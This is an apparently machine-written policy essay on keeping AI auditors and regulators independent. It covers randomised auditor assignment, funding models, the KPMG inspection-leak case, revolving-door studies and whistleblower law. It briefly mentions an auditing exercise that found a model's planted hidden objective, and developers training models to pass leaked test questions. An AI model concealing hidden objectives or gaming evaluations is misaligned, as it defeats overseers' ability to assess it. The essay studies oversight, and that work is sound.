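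On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

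| Rule or pledge | Must a developer have an audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, if large enough | Developer | Both chambers passed it |
| California SB 813 | No | Developer, if it wants one | In effect from January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | Developer | Registration compulsory from 2029 |
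| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Developer | Operating; signing is voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Not set by law | Pledged in September 2026 |
| White House accord | No | Not set by law | Signed in September 2026; unenforceable |

More laws may leave developers to choose and pay their auditors, as they typically would under licensing schemes. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, which would make the largest developers hire licensed verification organisations. Connecticut has authorised a pilot in which the state may approve up to five such organisations. Licensing keeps out the worst firms, but the rest can still compete for developers' business by being accommodating.

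### The Gujarat experiment

Since the 1990s, Gujarat had required its most polluting types of factory to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. A factory that broke the limits could face closure, so it had a strong reason to want a low reading.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and divided them at random. The old rules continued at 240 of them, and 233 received a package of changes:

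- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated some of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to those of the repeat checks.

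Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as you would expect if they had chosen numbers that let the factories pass.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the change didn't depend on finding more honest people.

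The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely the factories' emissions varied). Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment across the state.

We can't tell how much each part of the package contributed. Every factory in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and the possibility of a repeat check from the start, so no group had only one of these. Accuracy pay began a year later, but for everyone at once, and by then auditors had also had a year to learn how the checks worked. The higher fee may also have contributed, since some auditors may previously have invented readings because the factory's payment didn't cover the cost of taking them.

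A government that copies only the random assignment, for example, might get much less than the full benefit. Auditors who cannot lose the client have no reason to lie, but if nobody rechecks their findings, they also have little reason to do the work.

### How far the Gujarat results carry over to AI

A developer that needs a clean report to release a model has very similar incentives to a factory that needs one to stay open. In both cases, auditors may lose clients they disappoint. The experiment is also rare in measuring the effects on the audited companies, which changed their behaviour once auditors reported honestly.

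But an auditor can measure smoke with an instrument, and a second auditor should get nearly the same number. Two honest evaluators can disagree about whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon, because one may be better at drawing out its abilities. If a regulator paid evaluators for matching the results of a repeat check, they might stick to standard methods and avoid unusual tests that could find a new danger. Paying for accuracy would suit factual questions better, such as whether the developer followed its own release procedure or whether customers use the same model the auditor tested.

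Random checks also deter less when each auditor does few audits. If a regulator repeats 20% of audits, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance that at least one of those audits is repeated, while an auditor who falsifies one has a 20% chance. Gujarat's auditors handled many factories, but an AI auditor might have two or three clients. A regulator could solve this by repeating every audit of a frontier developer, or at least the most important tests in each. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is trivial for the companies, but the qualified people needed to repeat audits are scarce.

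That shortage also limits random assignment, which works well when a regulator can draw from hundreds of interchangeable auditors. If there are only a dozen specialist organisations, and some know only biology or only deception, a random draw may pick one that lacks the right expertise. A regulator could instead draw at random from the two or three qualified for each task, which would still stop the developer from choosing its favourite.

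### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer is the proposed change with the strongest evidence, although the Gujarat experiment tested it only in combination with other changes. There is disagreement about who should choose instead. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular system because there is so little research on the alternatives.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select, pay and rotate the assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from each of the largest companies, enough for several thorough audits a year. The fund could start without new legislation, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

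A voluntary fund would still depend on its members' goodwill. A developer that received a damaging report could stop paying, and one that never joined would save money and avoid scrutiny. The fund would also control only the money, so a company could accept the assessor the fund chose and then give that assessor very little access. A law that made both the contribution and the access compulsory would fix most of these problems, but it would sacrifice the voluntary fund's main advantage, speed.

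A public agency could collect a fee from each developer and assign the auditor, as in Gujarat. The auditor would not need to please the developer to win the next contract. Developers would object that an agency with little technical knowledge might choose badly and slowly.

Corruption is a more serious worry. Instead of winning over its own auditor, a developer could try to influence the official who assigns all of them, and one corrupt official might sell favourable assignments for years. A public, random draw leaves that official less influence to sell. The agency would also need an office to check the auditors' work, and its staff can leak information too. KPMG, for example, obtained confidential inspection lists from inside the body that oversees American auditors.

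The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so developers don't pay its staff and it doesn't need to win their next contract. Its staff can also handle classified information about weapons and foreign spies, which most private auditors cannot.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep pace with the technology. They also worry about putting so much power over AI in one institution. A government may want its own country's developers to beat foreign competitors, or may depend on their models for defence. Either gives it a conflict of interest as large as any private auditor's. Government evaluators also need access to the models, and where the law doesn't guarantee it, developers can withdraw it, as they can with METR.

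The Institute for Law and AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents wants to know how likely they are, so it would choose an auditor who reports the risk truthfully. Unlike a rating agency, it would lose its own money if it relied on an audit that understated the risk.

This works only up to the policy's payout limit. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, and a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The insurer expects to lose $1 million a year. If a $5 million inspection would halve that chance, the insurer would save only $500,000, although total expected damage would fall by $50 million. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate losses than to the catastrophes that most concern AI safety researchers. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI failures could affect many places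 at once, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. Insurers have already asked governments about excluding some AI risks from their policies.

**Rewards for vigilant auditors.** A government could also leave the auditing market private and change what that market rewards. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a mathematical model in which developers and private regulators gradually copy the most successful strategies. It compares two kinds of public payment to the private regulators, whose role is close to that of an auditor with enforcement powers.

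Under "bounty incentives", the government pays regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. This can backfire because developers behave well when watched closely, so careful regulators catch little and earn little. The regulators then cut back on effort, and unsafe behaviour returns. Under "vigilant incentives", the government pays regulators all the time but withholds the money from any that missed a danger they should have found. Careful regulators then earn a steady income even when every developer behaves well. Bova and colleagues favour vigilant incentives, though they tested them only in their model.

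The steady payment acts as a pay premium, so it deters lying only if somebody discovers the missed danger, which may happen years later or after a disaster. A government could speed up discovery by giving auditors test models with known faults. Goyal and colleagues describe an exercise of this kind, in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective and a team that could only query the model did not. Such a test measures skill, but measures honesty only if auditors cannot tell the planted faults from real ones. Otherwise a corrupt auditor could examine the test model carefully and still pass a model from a company that had bribed it.

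## How could regulators and officials be corrupted?

A company can corrupt an official with the prospect of a much better-paid job instead of cash. The accounting firm KPMG obtained its US regulator's inspection plans from people who had just joined the firm or hoped to. There is no comparable public case at an AI regulator, but the agencies that oversee AI developers are small, pay far less than the industry and hold secrets that developers want.

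### What officials could sell

| Officials | What they do | What a payer might want |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models | A dropped investigation, a smaller fine or early warning of a demand for documents |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Test models, often before release | A softer finding, the test questions or another developer's secrets |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Test models, mostly under voluntary agreements | The same, or a harsh finding about a competitor |
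| State attorneys general | Enforce state AI laws in court | A decision not to sue, or a cheap settlement |
| Export-control staff at the US Commerce Department | License foreign sales of advanced chips and investigate smuggling | A licence, or a warning before an inspection |

The value of leniency to a developer depends on what the agency could otherwise do to it. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. AISI can't fine anyone or stop a release, so its staff have less leniency to sell. But they see unreleased models from several developers, and a rival or a foreign intelligence service might pay more for those secrets than any developer would pay for a favorable report.

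The people most likely to bribe an officer who enforces chip export controls are smugglers and foreign buyers who cannot get the chips legally.

### Small teams and large pay gaps

A small agency may have only two or three people who can judge a particular danger, such as whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If their colleagues defer to them, a developer needs to win over only one or two. Those colleagues would also struggle to notice a dishonest finding. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine industries and estimates that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, as it does for nuclear safety. The paper describes this estimate as a rough first attempt.

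Developers pay so much more than governments that a job offer amounts to a large payment to an official. A US official at the 2025 General Schedule cap of $195,200 who took a $500,000 job at a developer would gain about $1.2 million over four years, not counting shares. By comparison, an official with no scruples in the earlier invented example would accept a bribe of about $0.5 million.

But only the part of the raise that depends on a favour is a payment for it. An expert whom any developer would hire gains little from a corrupt offer, because an honest offer would pay about the same. A corrupt offer is worth most to an official who couldn't get such a job on merit, or who thinks their agency no longer values them.

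### Where legal influence ends

Companies may lobby officials, give money to candidates and hire people who used to regulate them. Each of these is bribery only if the official agrees to do something in return. US courts require especially clear proof for campaign contributions. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a contribution counts as extortion by an official only if the official explicitly promised something for it. Most state attorneys general are elected, so one could accept donations from a developer's executives and decline to sue the developer without breaking the law.

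Rewards given to state and local officials after an official act are also hard to prosecute. The Supreme Court ruled in *Snyder v. United States* (2024) that the main federal statute on bribing these officials does not cover such rewards unless they were agreed beforehand. State laws may still forbid them. Federal officials face a stricter rule on jobs and may not work on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating employment.

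Legal influence is common and much easier to see than bribery. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) cites figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. A company that can get a law weakened has less reason to bribe the people who enforce it.

In 17 interviews in January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts how industry might achieve "regulatory capture", meaning a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting, such as persuading policymakers that regulation would lose an AI race with China. Thirteen named advocacy and nine named the control of information, but only four named donations and gifts. One academic described favours that fall below the thresholds in ethics rules,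 such as invitations to speak, and government posts that outside parties pay for.

Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US policy. They disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it oversees. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected one after AI rules took effect, because companies would compete to hire the people who had written the rules. The sample was small, and the researchers chose it partly through referrals. They did not approach anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, so the interviews record how outsiders saw the companies.

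In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for 27 patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025. The events were the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They drew the patterns from research and media reports, and found 249 instances in the articles. The most common kinds were "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

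Not all of the 249 instances are acts of corruption. An executive who argues that a rule would stifle innovation may sincerely believe it, and may sometimes be right. The articles also come from periods when companies were lobbying hard and journalists were watching closely, so the count is a poor guide to how often such instances occur in ordinary months.

Neither study measures bribery. Wei and colleagues left bribes and private threats out of their discussion because they considered them less relevant to the United States, so their results don't show whether bribery occurs. Birhane and colleagues noted political donations and officials who own equity in companies they regulate, but a secret payment would appear in their data only if a journalist had already uncovered it.

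### How KPMG got its regulator's secrets

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It is a non-profit supervised by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Each year it selects some of a big firm's audits for inspection and keeps the list secret until shortly beforehand, so that the firm cannot improve its paperwork first. KPMG failed 54% of its inspections in 2014, according to *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an account by the US watchdog group POGO that draws on trial testimony.

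In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had been inspecting the firm for the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. His pay rose from about $240,000 to $525,000. He took confidential PCAOB documents with him. Sweet testified that on his second day David Middendorf, who ran KPMG's national office, told him to remember where his paycheck came from. That week, Sweet handed over a list of planned inspections. Middendorf testified that he had asked Sweet to share only what he was allowed to.

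Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB inspector who inspected KPMG, told Sweet she would love to join the firm too. While still at the regulator, she sent him confidential information from a personal account. By Sweet's account, she also asked him whether to report a possible problem in a KPMG audit, and agreed when he advised her not to. He later helped her get a job at KPMG. Sweet said another PCAOB employee sent him a résumé and was then lenient with the firm in an inspection.

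After Holder moved to KPMG, she got her information from Jeffrey Wada, an inspections leader whom the PCAOB had passed over for promotion. In March 2016 he gave her the names of bank audits due for inspection. KPMG staff secretly reviewed those audits again while they could still amend the files without flagging the changes, and the inspection results improved. In January 2017 Wada gave her a preliminary list of that year's inspections, along with his résumé. "I am now trying to sell myself to KPMG," he wrote to her. A few weeks later he read her the final list over the phone.

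Wada never moved to KPMG. According to the evidence at trial, he gave the firm two years of inspection plans in return for only the hope of a job. The scheme ended in 2017 after Sweet told a KPMG partner that one of her audits was on the list, and the partner reported it to her supervisor.

In March 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the United States, according to *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison. Wada got nine months, according to the office's *Former PCAOB Employee Sentenced For Scheme To Steal Confidential PCAOB Information*. Sweet, Holder and two KPMG partners, Thomas Whittle and David Britt, pleaded guilty.

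None of the six convictions survived. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in another case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that a regulator's confidential plans are not "property" under the wire-fraud statute. Prosecutors then conceded that they had not proved the PCAOB's lists were property either, and in December 2023 the court sent the case back for dismissal, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Holder's convictions were the last to be thrown out, in March 2024, after she had already served eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

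Other penalties remained. KPMG paid $50 million and admitted the facts, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), though the penalty also covered cheating by staff on training exams. The SEC barred all six people from appearing before it, and most lost or surrendered their accounting licences, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024).

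An AI regulator has similar plans, such as which models it will test next and what it will ask them. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. After *Blaszczak*, US prosecutors may struggle to use fraud law against an official who leaks such plans. They could still charge a federal official with bribery, but would have to prove that the official leaked the plans in exchange for something, which can be as vague as Wada's hope of a job. Fraud law is more likely to cover an official who sells a developer's weights or training methods, because those are confidential business information.

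### Does the prospect of a job make officials lenient?

The KPMG case involved a few people who broke the rules. Researchers have also studied whether the ordinary hope of a private-sector job changes how officials behave, and their findings differ by agency.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied more than a million US patent applications. Law firms file most applications, and they often hire the government examiners who decide on them. Examiners who later moved to a law firm had granted it 12.6% to 17.6% more patents than they otherwise would have.

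The patent office assigns applications within each specialist group more or less at random, and the patents examiners granted to their future employers went on to receive 21% to 27% fewer citations, a sign of lower quality. Both facts make it less likely that examiners simply liked those firms' work. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postcode as their eventual employer, where they might have hoped to work. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding would produce the same pattern as an explicit deal.

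deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, found roughly the opposite at the SEC. They traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher while in government. Moving from a typical firm to one at the 75th percentile of specialisation went with 28% higher damages, and with a 7.4% higher likelihood that the SEC had charged the company's chief executive.

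The likely reason is that these law firms wanted people who could win cases, and lawyers could demonstrate that skill by winning cases for the SEC. However, some measures of enforcement were weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. The data also start only once the SEC had filed a case, so they would not show a lawyer doing a future employer a favour by never bringing charges.

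Movement from the private sector into the regulator seemed to matter less. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who hadn't. This is mildly reassuring for agencies that recruit from AI developers. But a lawyer's old firm usually represents many clients, whereas a former OpenAI engineer at CAISI might be testing OpenAI's own models.

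Like a patent examiner, an evaluator at AISI or CAISI may judge work submitted by the organisation they hope to join, and few outsiders can tell whether a judgement was generous. But developers also want to hire people who find flaws in models, so an evaluator who discovers a serious one shows a potential employer their skill. I expect the incentive to find flaws to be stronger where the agency publishes its findings under the evaluators' names, and the incentive to be generous to be stronger where findings stay between the agency and the developer.

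### What each remedy can do

**Share bans and disclosure.** Banning officials from owning shares in the companies they oversee removes an obvious conflict of interest. US law already bars federal employees from working on matters in which they, their spouse or their minor children have a financial interest. A ban is harder to apply to a recruit from a privately held developer who can't yet sell their shares. The agency can keep that person away from their old employer's models, but a team of three may then lose the member who understands those models best.

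Financial disclosure would not have caught Wada, who had no money or firm job offer to declare. A better rule for cases like his would require officials to report any approach to or from a company they oversee, including sending a résumé, and to recuse themselves from its cases immediately. Wada might have ignored this rule, but the PCAOB could then have easily proved a breach from his email to Holder.

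**Cooling-off periods.** The PCAOB's rule made former staff wait a year before they could practise before the board, and barred them from doing so on matters they had worked on. It did not stop Sweet from joining the firm he had inspected. US federal rules similarly restrict former officials from lobbying their old colleagues, but generally let them advise a new employer behind the scenes. EU officials, by contrast, must report any job they take within two years of leaving, and their institution can forbid it.

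A ban on joining the company at all would have protected the PCAOB's secrets better. Whittle told Sweet that Sweet was most valuable to KPMG on his first day, because what he knew would go out of date. An AI agency could base the length of such a ban on how long its secrets stay useful. Six months might be enough for someone who knows a testing schedule, while knowledge of a rival's training methods could justify a longer ban.

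Long waits before taking a private job can put off good recruits, as they can with auditors. For this reason, Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against reading their results as a case for cooling-off periods. They add that the hope of a private job may make examiners work harder. deHaan and colleagues think the SEC would have to pay more, or struggle to attract the best lawyers, if its lawyers could not move to private firms afterwards. An agency could reduce the harm by paying people while they wait. Paying ten departing specialists for six months at $195,200 a year would cost about $1 million.

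Companies can also limit their own hiring from regulators. KPMG told POGO that it no longer recruits directly from its regulators or directly hires anyone who worked on KPMG matters there. AI developers could make the same promise about evaluators, although each would worry that its rivals would break it.

Germany's federal government regularly moves staff between posts to prevent corruption. *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004) tested this idea with pairs of players, one acting as a potential briber and the other as an official. Some pairs stayed together, while others were randomly re-matched every round. Re-matching significantly reduced the size of bribes and how often officials made harmful decisions because of them.

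Rotation seems to work by reducing trust between firms and officials. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) reports a similar experiment, in which officials dealing with strangers more often kept the bribe and did nothing in return. German participants playing firms anticipated this and offered bribes less often. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) removed that uncertainty by studying officials who had committed to return the favour. Rotation then no longer changed how many firms offered bribes, but officials still accepted fewer of them.

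These games had small stakes, and they are a poor model of a job offer, because an official can believe that a famous company will pay a salary without having a long relationship with it. Small agencies also have few people to rotate. If each test of a developer's models is assigned at random to one of three biology specialists, any given specialist has an 80% chance of meeting the developer within four tests. Rotation would suit export licensing better, where many officers can handle the same kind of application.

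A rule that two people must approve a decision can become a formality at an agency, just as it can at a company. For example, the law requires a supervisor to review every patent application that a junior examiner has handled. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a rubber stamp, because supervisors are busy and rejecting work slows down their unit. An AI agency would need to give the second reviewer enough time and judge them on the errors they find instead of the number of cases they close.

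Outsiders can look for favouritism when an agency publishes the reasons for its decisions. Researchers could detect the patent examiners' leniency because they had records of who decided each application and where that person worked next. The SEC releases no data on suspects it investigated but did not charge, so nobody could run the same test on its decisions to drop a case. If an AI regulator published only its fines, outsiders would be unable to check its dropped cases either. It could instead record every decision to close an investigation, with the names of those responsible, and send the sensitive parts to an inspector outside the agency.

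All of these rules make hiring, which is already difficult, harder to some degree. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Few people can do that work. An agency that bars everyone with industry ties would have to rely on developers to explain their own models, and a developer can mislead an ignorant regulator without bribing anyone. Requirements to report job talks and publish reasons deter few recruits, so they are the best rules to start with. Long employment bans deter the most, and are easiest to justify for the handful of officials who see several developers' secrets.

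## Can rewards and protection for reporting outweigh bribes?

A reward for reporting can outweigh a modest bribe, though not the sum a state could pay for model weights. It also makes offering any bribe riskier, because the person offered it can earn money by reporting it. Protection from retaliation makes rewards more effective, since people who expect to lose their jobs for reporting need a larger reward. The main laws on AI whistleblowers offer no rewards, and they don't clearly protect someone who reports an attempted bribe.

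### How a reward changes the decision

The invented engineer in the earlier example would accept a bribe above $1.8 million, but only because refusing it earned nothing. Suppose the company now pays $1 million to anyone who reports a genuine offer, and the engineer sees a 50% chance of receiving the money. If R is the reward and q is the chance of getting it, a person without scruples accepts only when:

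(1 − p)B > p(L + F) + qR

With the same 30% chance of detection, the smallest bribe worth taking rises to $2.5 million.

A colleague who notices the bribe must also decide whether to report it. Suppose reporting carries a 30% chance of losing $1 million in future pay, an expected loss of $300,000. Without a reward, a self-interested colleague would say nothing. With the reward, which is worth $500,000 on average, the colleague gains an average of $200,000 by reporting. If colleagues notice 40% of bribes and half of their reports lead to punishment, the detection probability rises from 30% to 44%.

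| Situation | Smallest bribe worth taking |
|---|---|
| No reward | $1.8 million |
| Reward, but colleagues notice nothing | $2.5 million |
| Reward, and colleagues report what they notice | $4.2 million |

The company pays a reward only when someone reports a real bribe offer. Ten such reports a year would cost at most $10 million, compared with $2.33 billion for the company-wide pay rise in the earlier example.

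Rewards can also prompt reports from people who would never take a bribe. In the earlier example of a two-person rule, 60% of the people a briber approached refused but said nothing. If a reward persuades half of them to report, a briber who keeps trying has a 14% chance of recruiting one insider before someone reports, down from 25%. The chance of recruiting two falls from about 6% to 2%. A report can also let the FBI record the briber's next meeting, as happened in the Tesla case.

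No realistic reward would match a state's largest offer. The reward would have to be about $137 million for the engineer to refuse a $100 million bribe.

A developer has good reason to reward staff who report a bribe offer from a rival or a spy, and it can do so without a new law. But it has no reason to reward an auditor who reports a bribe from the developer itself, so a government would have to fund that reward.

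### Who uncovers fraud, and whether money helps

The best-known evidence is about accounting fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles on each to identify who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, journalists and industry-specific regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

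Dyck and colleagues tested whether money encourages employees to report fraud by comparing healthcare with other industries. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These rewards are much more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The whistleblowers whose False Claims Act cases had settled received an average of $46.7 million.

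The difference remained after controlling for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. Healthcare could still differ in other ways, and the sample contains only detected frauds. But the size of the difference makes it hard to argue that money is irrelevant.

Protection alone did less to encourage reporting. Among whistleblowing employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Congress strengthened whistleblower protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this had any effect, although their data ended only two years later. The share of cases exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after accounting scandals and a new standard that made auditors more responsible for finding fraud, but an auditor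 who exposed a client was still more likely to lose that client.

The SEC has run its own reward scheme since Congress authorised it in 2010. When penalties exceed $1 million, it pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The following year it awarded more than $158 million to 65 people and received about 26,000 tips, as the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) reports. One person received $279 million for exposing wrongdoing at the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC payouts to whistleblowers plummet despite record surge in tips* (2023). Ericsson had paid about $1 billion to settle US charges that included bribing foreign officials.

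The average payout in 2026 was only about $6,000 per tip. Many tips are worthless, and most awards are for tips from earlier years, so an insider with good evidence can expect far more. Still, q in the formula could be well below 50%. Lawyers told the Los Angeles Times that whistleblowers can wait years for payment even after the SEC has penalised the company.

We know less about whether rewards prevent fraud in the first place. Heemin Lee of Baruch College studied companies subject to state laws that let citizens sue over fraud and share the proceeds, and found that such laws can help deter it, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*

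Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty would work badly for many AI bribes. A foreign intelligence service will not pay a US fine, and an engineer who sells secrets may have little money left to collect. Linwei Ding's fine and restitution came to about $214,000, well below the $1 million in penalties that the SEC requires before it pays an award. A 30% share would be about $64,000. A reward for reporting stolen AI secrets would need to be a fixed sum from a dedicated fund.

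### Letting the briber go free

In 2011 the economist Kaushik Basu proposed another way to encourage reports, aimed at "harassment bribes", which officials demand for services people are already entitled to, such as a passport. The law would punish only the official, so the person who paid could report the bribe safely.

Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2013), in *Letting the Briber Go Free*, tested this with students in India. An official and a citizen each received 500 rupees if the official asked for nothing. The official could demand up to 200 rupees, and a citizen who refused ended up with 50. A paid bribe had a 5% chance of being discovered if the citizen stayed quiet and a 40% chance if the citizen reported it. Discovery cost the official 250 rupees. It cost the citizen the same under the ordinary rules, but under Basu's rule the citizen paid no fine and got the bribe back.

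An official who demanded 200 rupees could expect to finish with about 628 if the citizen kept quiet, but only 470 if the citizen reported it. Officials who expected a report were therefore better off asking for nothing. Basu's rule raised the share of citizens who reported demands from 25% to 59%, and the share of officials who made them fell from 38% to 24%, according to ISBInsight, the research magazine of the Indian School of Business.

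In another version, an official who escaped conviction could spend 50 rupees to take 150 from the citizen. Fewer citizens reported bribes when officials could retaliate this way. Abbink and colleagues concluded that citizens reported mainly because they thought it was right, and that refunding the bribe might not be necessary. Some AI staff may likewise report a bribe without being paid, as long as they feel safe.

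Basu's rule would suit cases where an official threatens to hold up a developer's licence unless it pays. It would be a mistake for most of the bribes that threaten AI companies, because both sides want those deals. Abbink and colleagues cite an experiment by Engel, Görg and Yu on such bribes, in which punishing only the official led to more corruption, probably because a briber who can't be punished can threaten to report an official who takes the money and does nothing in return.

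Under a better rule for AI bribes, whichever side reported first would escape punishment. Competition authorities already treat cartels this way, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. Neither bribery experiment tested such a rule, and both used small stakes.

### What protects AI workers now

General whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in June 2024 that many of the AI risks they feared were not yet illegal. This gap matters less for bribery, which is usually a crime, so an engineer who reports a bribed colleague may have better protection than one who reports a dangerous model.

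California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from using contracts or policies to stop "covered employees" from reporting catastrophic risks or violations of the Act. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This definition excludes contractors, outside auditors and most engineers. Even for covered employees, a report that a recruiter offered money for a training method would rarely qualify for protection. An employee making such a report would have to rely on California's general labour law, which protects reports of suspected crimes.

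New York legislators removed protections for employees from the RAISE Act before passing it in 2025, so staff there depend mainly on the state's general labour law. That law covers many individual contractors but focuses on wrongdoing by the employer. Illinois also has a general Whistleblower Act, and the yearly audits under SB 315 would give staff someone outside the company to tell about a bribe.

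The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and lets them go directly to the authorities. The directive should cover a bribe to hide a breach of the AI Act, but it might not cover a bribe for trade secrets unless a member state has extended it to other crimes.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

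The bill covers reports of security lapses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology. It would probably cover a report from an employee who saw a colleague accept money from a foreign agent. It is less clear whether it would cover a report from someone who refused a bribe, because a refused bribe is not obviously a security lapse.

| Law or bill | Contractors | Outside auditors | Report of an attempted bribe | Reward |
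|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No | Rarely | No |
| New York general law | Many individuals | Unclear | If the employer is involved | No |
| Illinois general law | Mostly no | Unclear | If the employer is involved | No |
| EU directive | Yes | Probably | If it concerns a breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law | No |
| Federal bill (pending) | Yes | Unclear | Possibly, if it reveals a security lapse | No |

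Several of these entries are unclear because an evaluator employed by a separate organisation may have no contract of their own with the developer. Government evaluators in the United States are better protected, since the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants who expose illegal conduct.

Some rewards are available under other laws. The SEC could pay someone who showed that a developer had bribed its auditor and then misled investors. In 2024 the Justice Department began a three-year pilot that offers rewards for information about companies that bribe officials. Neither scheme is designed for an engineer who reports that a stranger offered money for model weights.

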